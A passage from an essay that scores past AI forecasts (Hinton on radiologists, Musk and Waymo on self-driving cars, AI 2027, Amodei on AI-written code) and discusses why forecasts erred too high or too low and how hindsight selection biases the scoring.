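Others changed their minds without making a formal forecast. Wiblin says the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take another decade to make them work, but wrote two months later that they were transforming the profession. Wiblin had just prepared an episode on why experts expected slower progress, and calls it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published." The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted in February 2026 was a similar forecast, but it included a date, so later models could clearly show that it was wrong.

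### Radiologists and self-driving cars

The best-known overestimate came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Both dates have passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton now admits the prediction was wrong and that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

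Hinton extrapolated from a real trend. Image classifiers had improved very quickly since 2012, and they continued to improve. His mistake was to assume that software that read images well would replace radiologists. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to make and take legal responsibility for the result, none of which the trend in accuracy measured.

Self-driving cars seem at first to fit the same pattern. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In late 2025 the largest fleet, Waymo's, had about 2,500, still 8.6 doublings short of a million.

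But here a forecaster who did extrapolate the technical measure would have been wrong too. Companies testing in California must report how often a human driver has to take over from the software. Waymo's test cars drove an average of 1,244 miles between takeovers in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016. At that rate of improvement, the figure for 2020 would have been about 1.5 million miles, far longer than an ordinary driver goes between crashes. The actual figure was 29,945. The extrapolation was 5.6 doublings too high, while persistence was only 2.5 too low, giving a skill of −3.9. (Companies have some freedom in deciding what counts as a takeover, so even the measured trend is rough.)

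The window had only two data points, and the easiest failures were probably fixed first. Progress never stopped, and between 2016 and 2020 the distance doubled about every 19 months, which is fast compared with many industries. But the cars needed to handle rare situations reliably before anyone could remove the driver.

### Extrapolating or declining to

Sorted by what the forecasters actually did, the errors fall into a rough pattern:

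| Forecast | What it was based on | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, MATH | Judgement, with almost no trend available | Too low |
| Tournament, AI questions | Judgement and general base rates | Too low |
| Todd in August 2025 | Halfway between the old and new trends | Mostly too low |
| Cotra in January 2026 | The old trend, plus a little | About right or too low |
| AI 2027 | An accelerating trend | Somewhat too high, except revenue |
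| Hinton on radiologists | A trend in accuracy, applied to a job | Too high |
| Waymo's miles between takeovers | A trend from two points | Too high |

Most forecasters who underestimated AI capabilities either declined to extrapolate or combined the recent trend with a slower one. Most forecasts that were too high relied on a very short period of data or inferred real-world consequences from progress on a measure. Over a year or two, extending the recent trend would have predicted the measured quantity better than most of the experts in this record did.

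Choosing which forecasts to score in hindsight, however, can make forecasters look either too bold or too cautious. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, it marks four as missed: Hinton's on radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Todd, covering much the same period, finds that almost everyone was too cautious. Both can be right, because bold claims attract attention, while a survey collects answers from everyone asked.

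The Ledger's verdicts also ignore the size of an error. In March 2025, Amodei said his prediction would come true within three to six months. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. The prediction was clearly wrong about all code, but it was only about a year late for his own company. A yes-or-no score treats it the same as the prediction of a million robotaxis. Yes-or-no results can also hide progress. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful, yet Faisal reports that they rated one model's work "borderline above the bar," when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar."

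Todd's sample is weak too, because it covers a single 18-month period in which progress sped up. Anyone who had extended the older, slower trend was bound to be too low on nearly everything. The chance of five unbiased forecasts all being too low would be 1 in 32 if their errors were independent, but could be as high as 1 in 2 if one common cause drove all five outcomes. Mathematics scores, programming scores and time horizons all depend on the same models and training methods, so errors in forecasting them are closer to one surprise than to several.

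LEAP's questions are better evidence than a list drawn up afterwards, because the institute fixed them before anyone knew the answers. But question writers tend to pick benchmarks that current models fail and that researchers are trying hard to beat, and scores on such benchmarks rise quickly. Asking a panel in 2025 about hydrogen prices, driverless trucks and the number of radiologists would probably have led to a different conclusion about whether optimism was justified.

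A forecaster who reads this record may decide to raise new forecasts because past ones were too low. This assumes that new forecasts would otherwise be too low as well, which is the "yesterday's weather" argument applied to forecasting errors. But the direction of the errors can change quickly. In August 2025, just before progress sped up, Greenblatt lowered his probability of very fast progress after GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of the 8-hour horizon he had thought plausible.
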